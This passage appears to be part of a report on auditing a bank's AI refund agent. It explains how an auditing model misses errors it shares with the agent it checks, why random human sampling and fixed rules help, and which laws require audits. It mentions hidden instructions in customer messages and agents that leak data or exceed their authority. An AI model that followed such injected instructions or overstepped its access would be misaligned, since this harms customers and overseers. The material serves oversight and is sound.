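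An auditing agent will miss errors that it shares with the refund agent. If both misread foreign-currency fees, which appear in 5% of cases, the auditing agent will pass all 2,500 of those cases. The bank could then report that it had checked every case and found no problem with foreign fees. A person who read 60 randomly chosen cases would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one with a foreign fee, and would probably notice the mistake.

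The bank should therefore have people check a random sample of the cases that the auditing agent passed, without seeing its verdict. Fixed rules can also check every case, and they don't miss things for the same reasons a language model does. For example, a query for duplicate payments works the same way whether or not a customer's message contains a hidden instruction. The auditing agent is most useful for questions that require understanding language, such as whether a refusal gave a false reason. It will also raise false alarms, and the bank needs to budget for them as it does in its ordinary monitoring.

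### Which laws require an audit

New laws on AI audits mostly concern the companies that build models. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but only of large developers, and using an agent doesn't make a bank a developer. California's registry covers auditors. Such a registry may help a company find an auditor or check an auditor's identity, but it doesn't prove that the auditors listed do good work, or by itself require anyone to have an agent audited.

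The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but no company that only uses agents did. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

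Audits of developers may still help the bank by making a model safer and producing findings the bank can read. But an auditor at OpenAI's offices won't see the bank's refund policy or notice that its agent can access mortgage files.

Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, providers of systems for credit scoring or hiring rely on their own internal checks to show that they meet the Act's requirements. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need it under other EU laws. The bank's credit agent could therefore reach the market without an independent audit. The British government's AI risk management toolkit, published in September 2026 for the public sector, also relies mainly on self-assessment. It recommends that people "independent from the AI project team" run some tests but doesn't specify how independent they should be.

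New York City's law on hiring tools is the clearest exception, because it applies to the companies that use them. An employer may use an automated tool to help choose candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. An agent that ranks CVs could come under this law, but the audit wouldn't show whether the agent leaks applications or exceeds its authority. The law defines independence in terms of the auditor's interests and doesn't address whether the auditor uses the same model as the hiring tool.

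Financial regulators can also order reviews of individual firms. Under section 166 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act, the FCA can require a bank to obtain a report from a "skilled person", or appoint one itself, and the bank pays. The FCA could use this power if the refund agent had harmed many customers. A bank that wants an independent review before the FCA orders one has to arrange it itself. Its contract with the vendor should give the auditor access to the logs, the version history and a copy of the agent to test.
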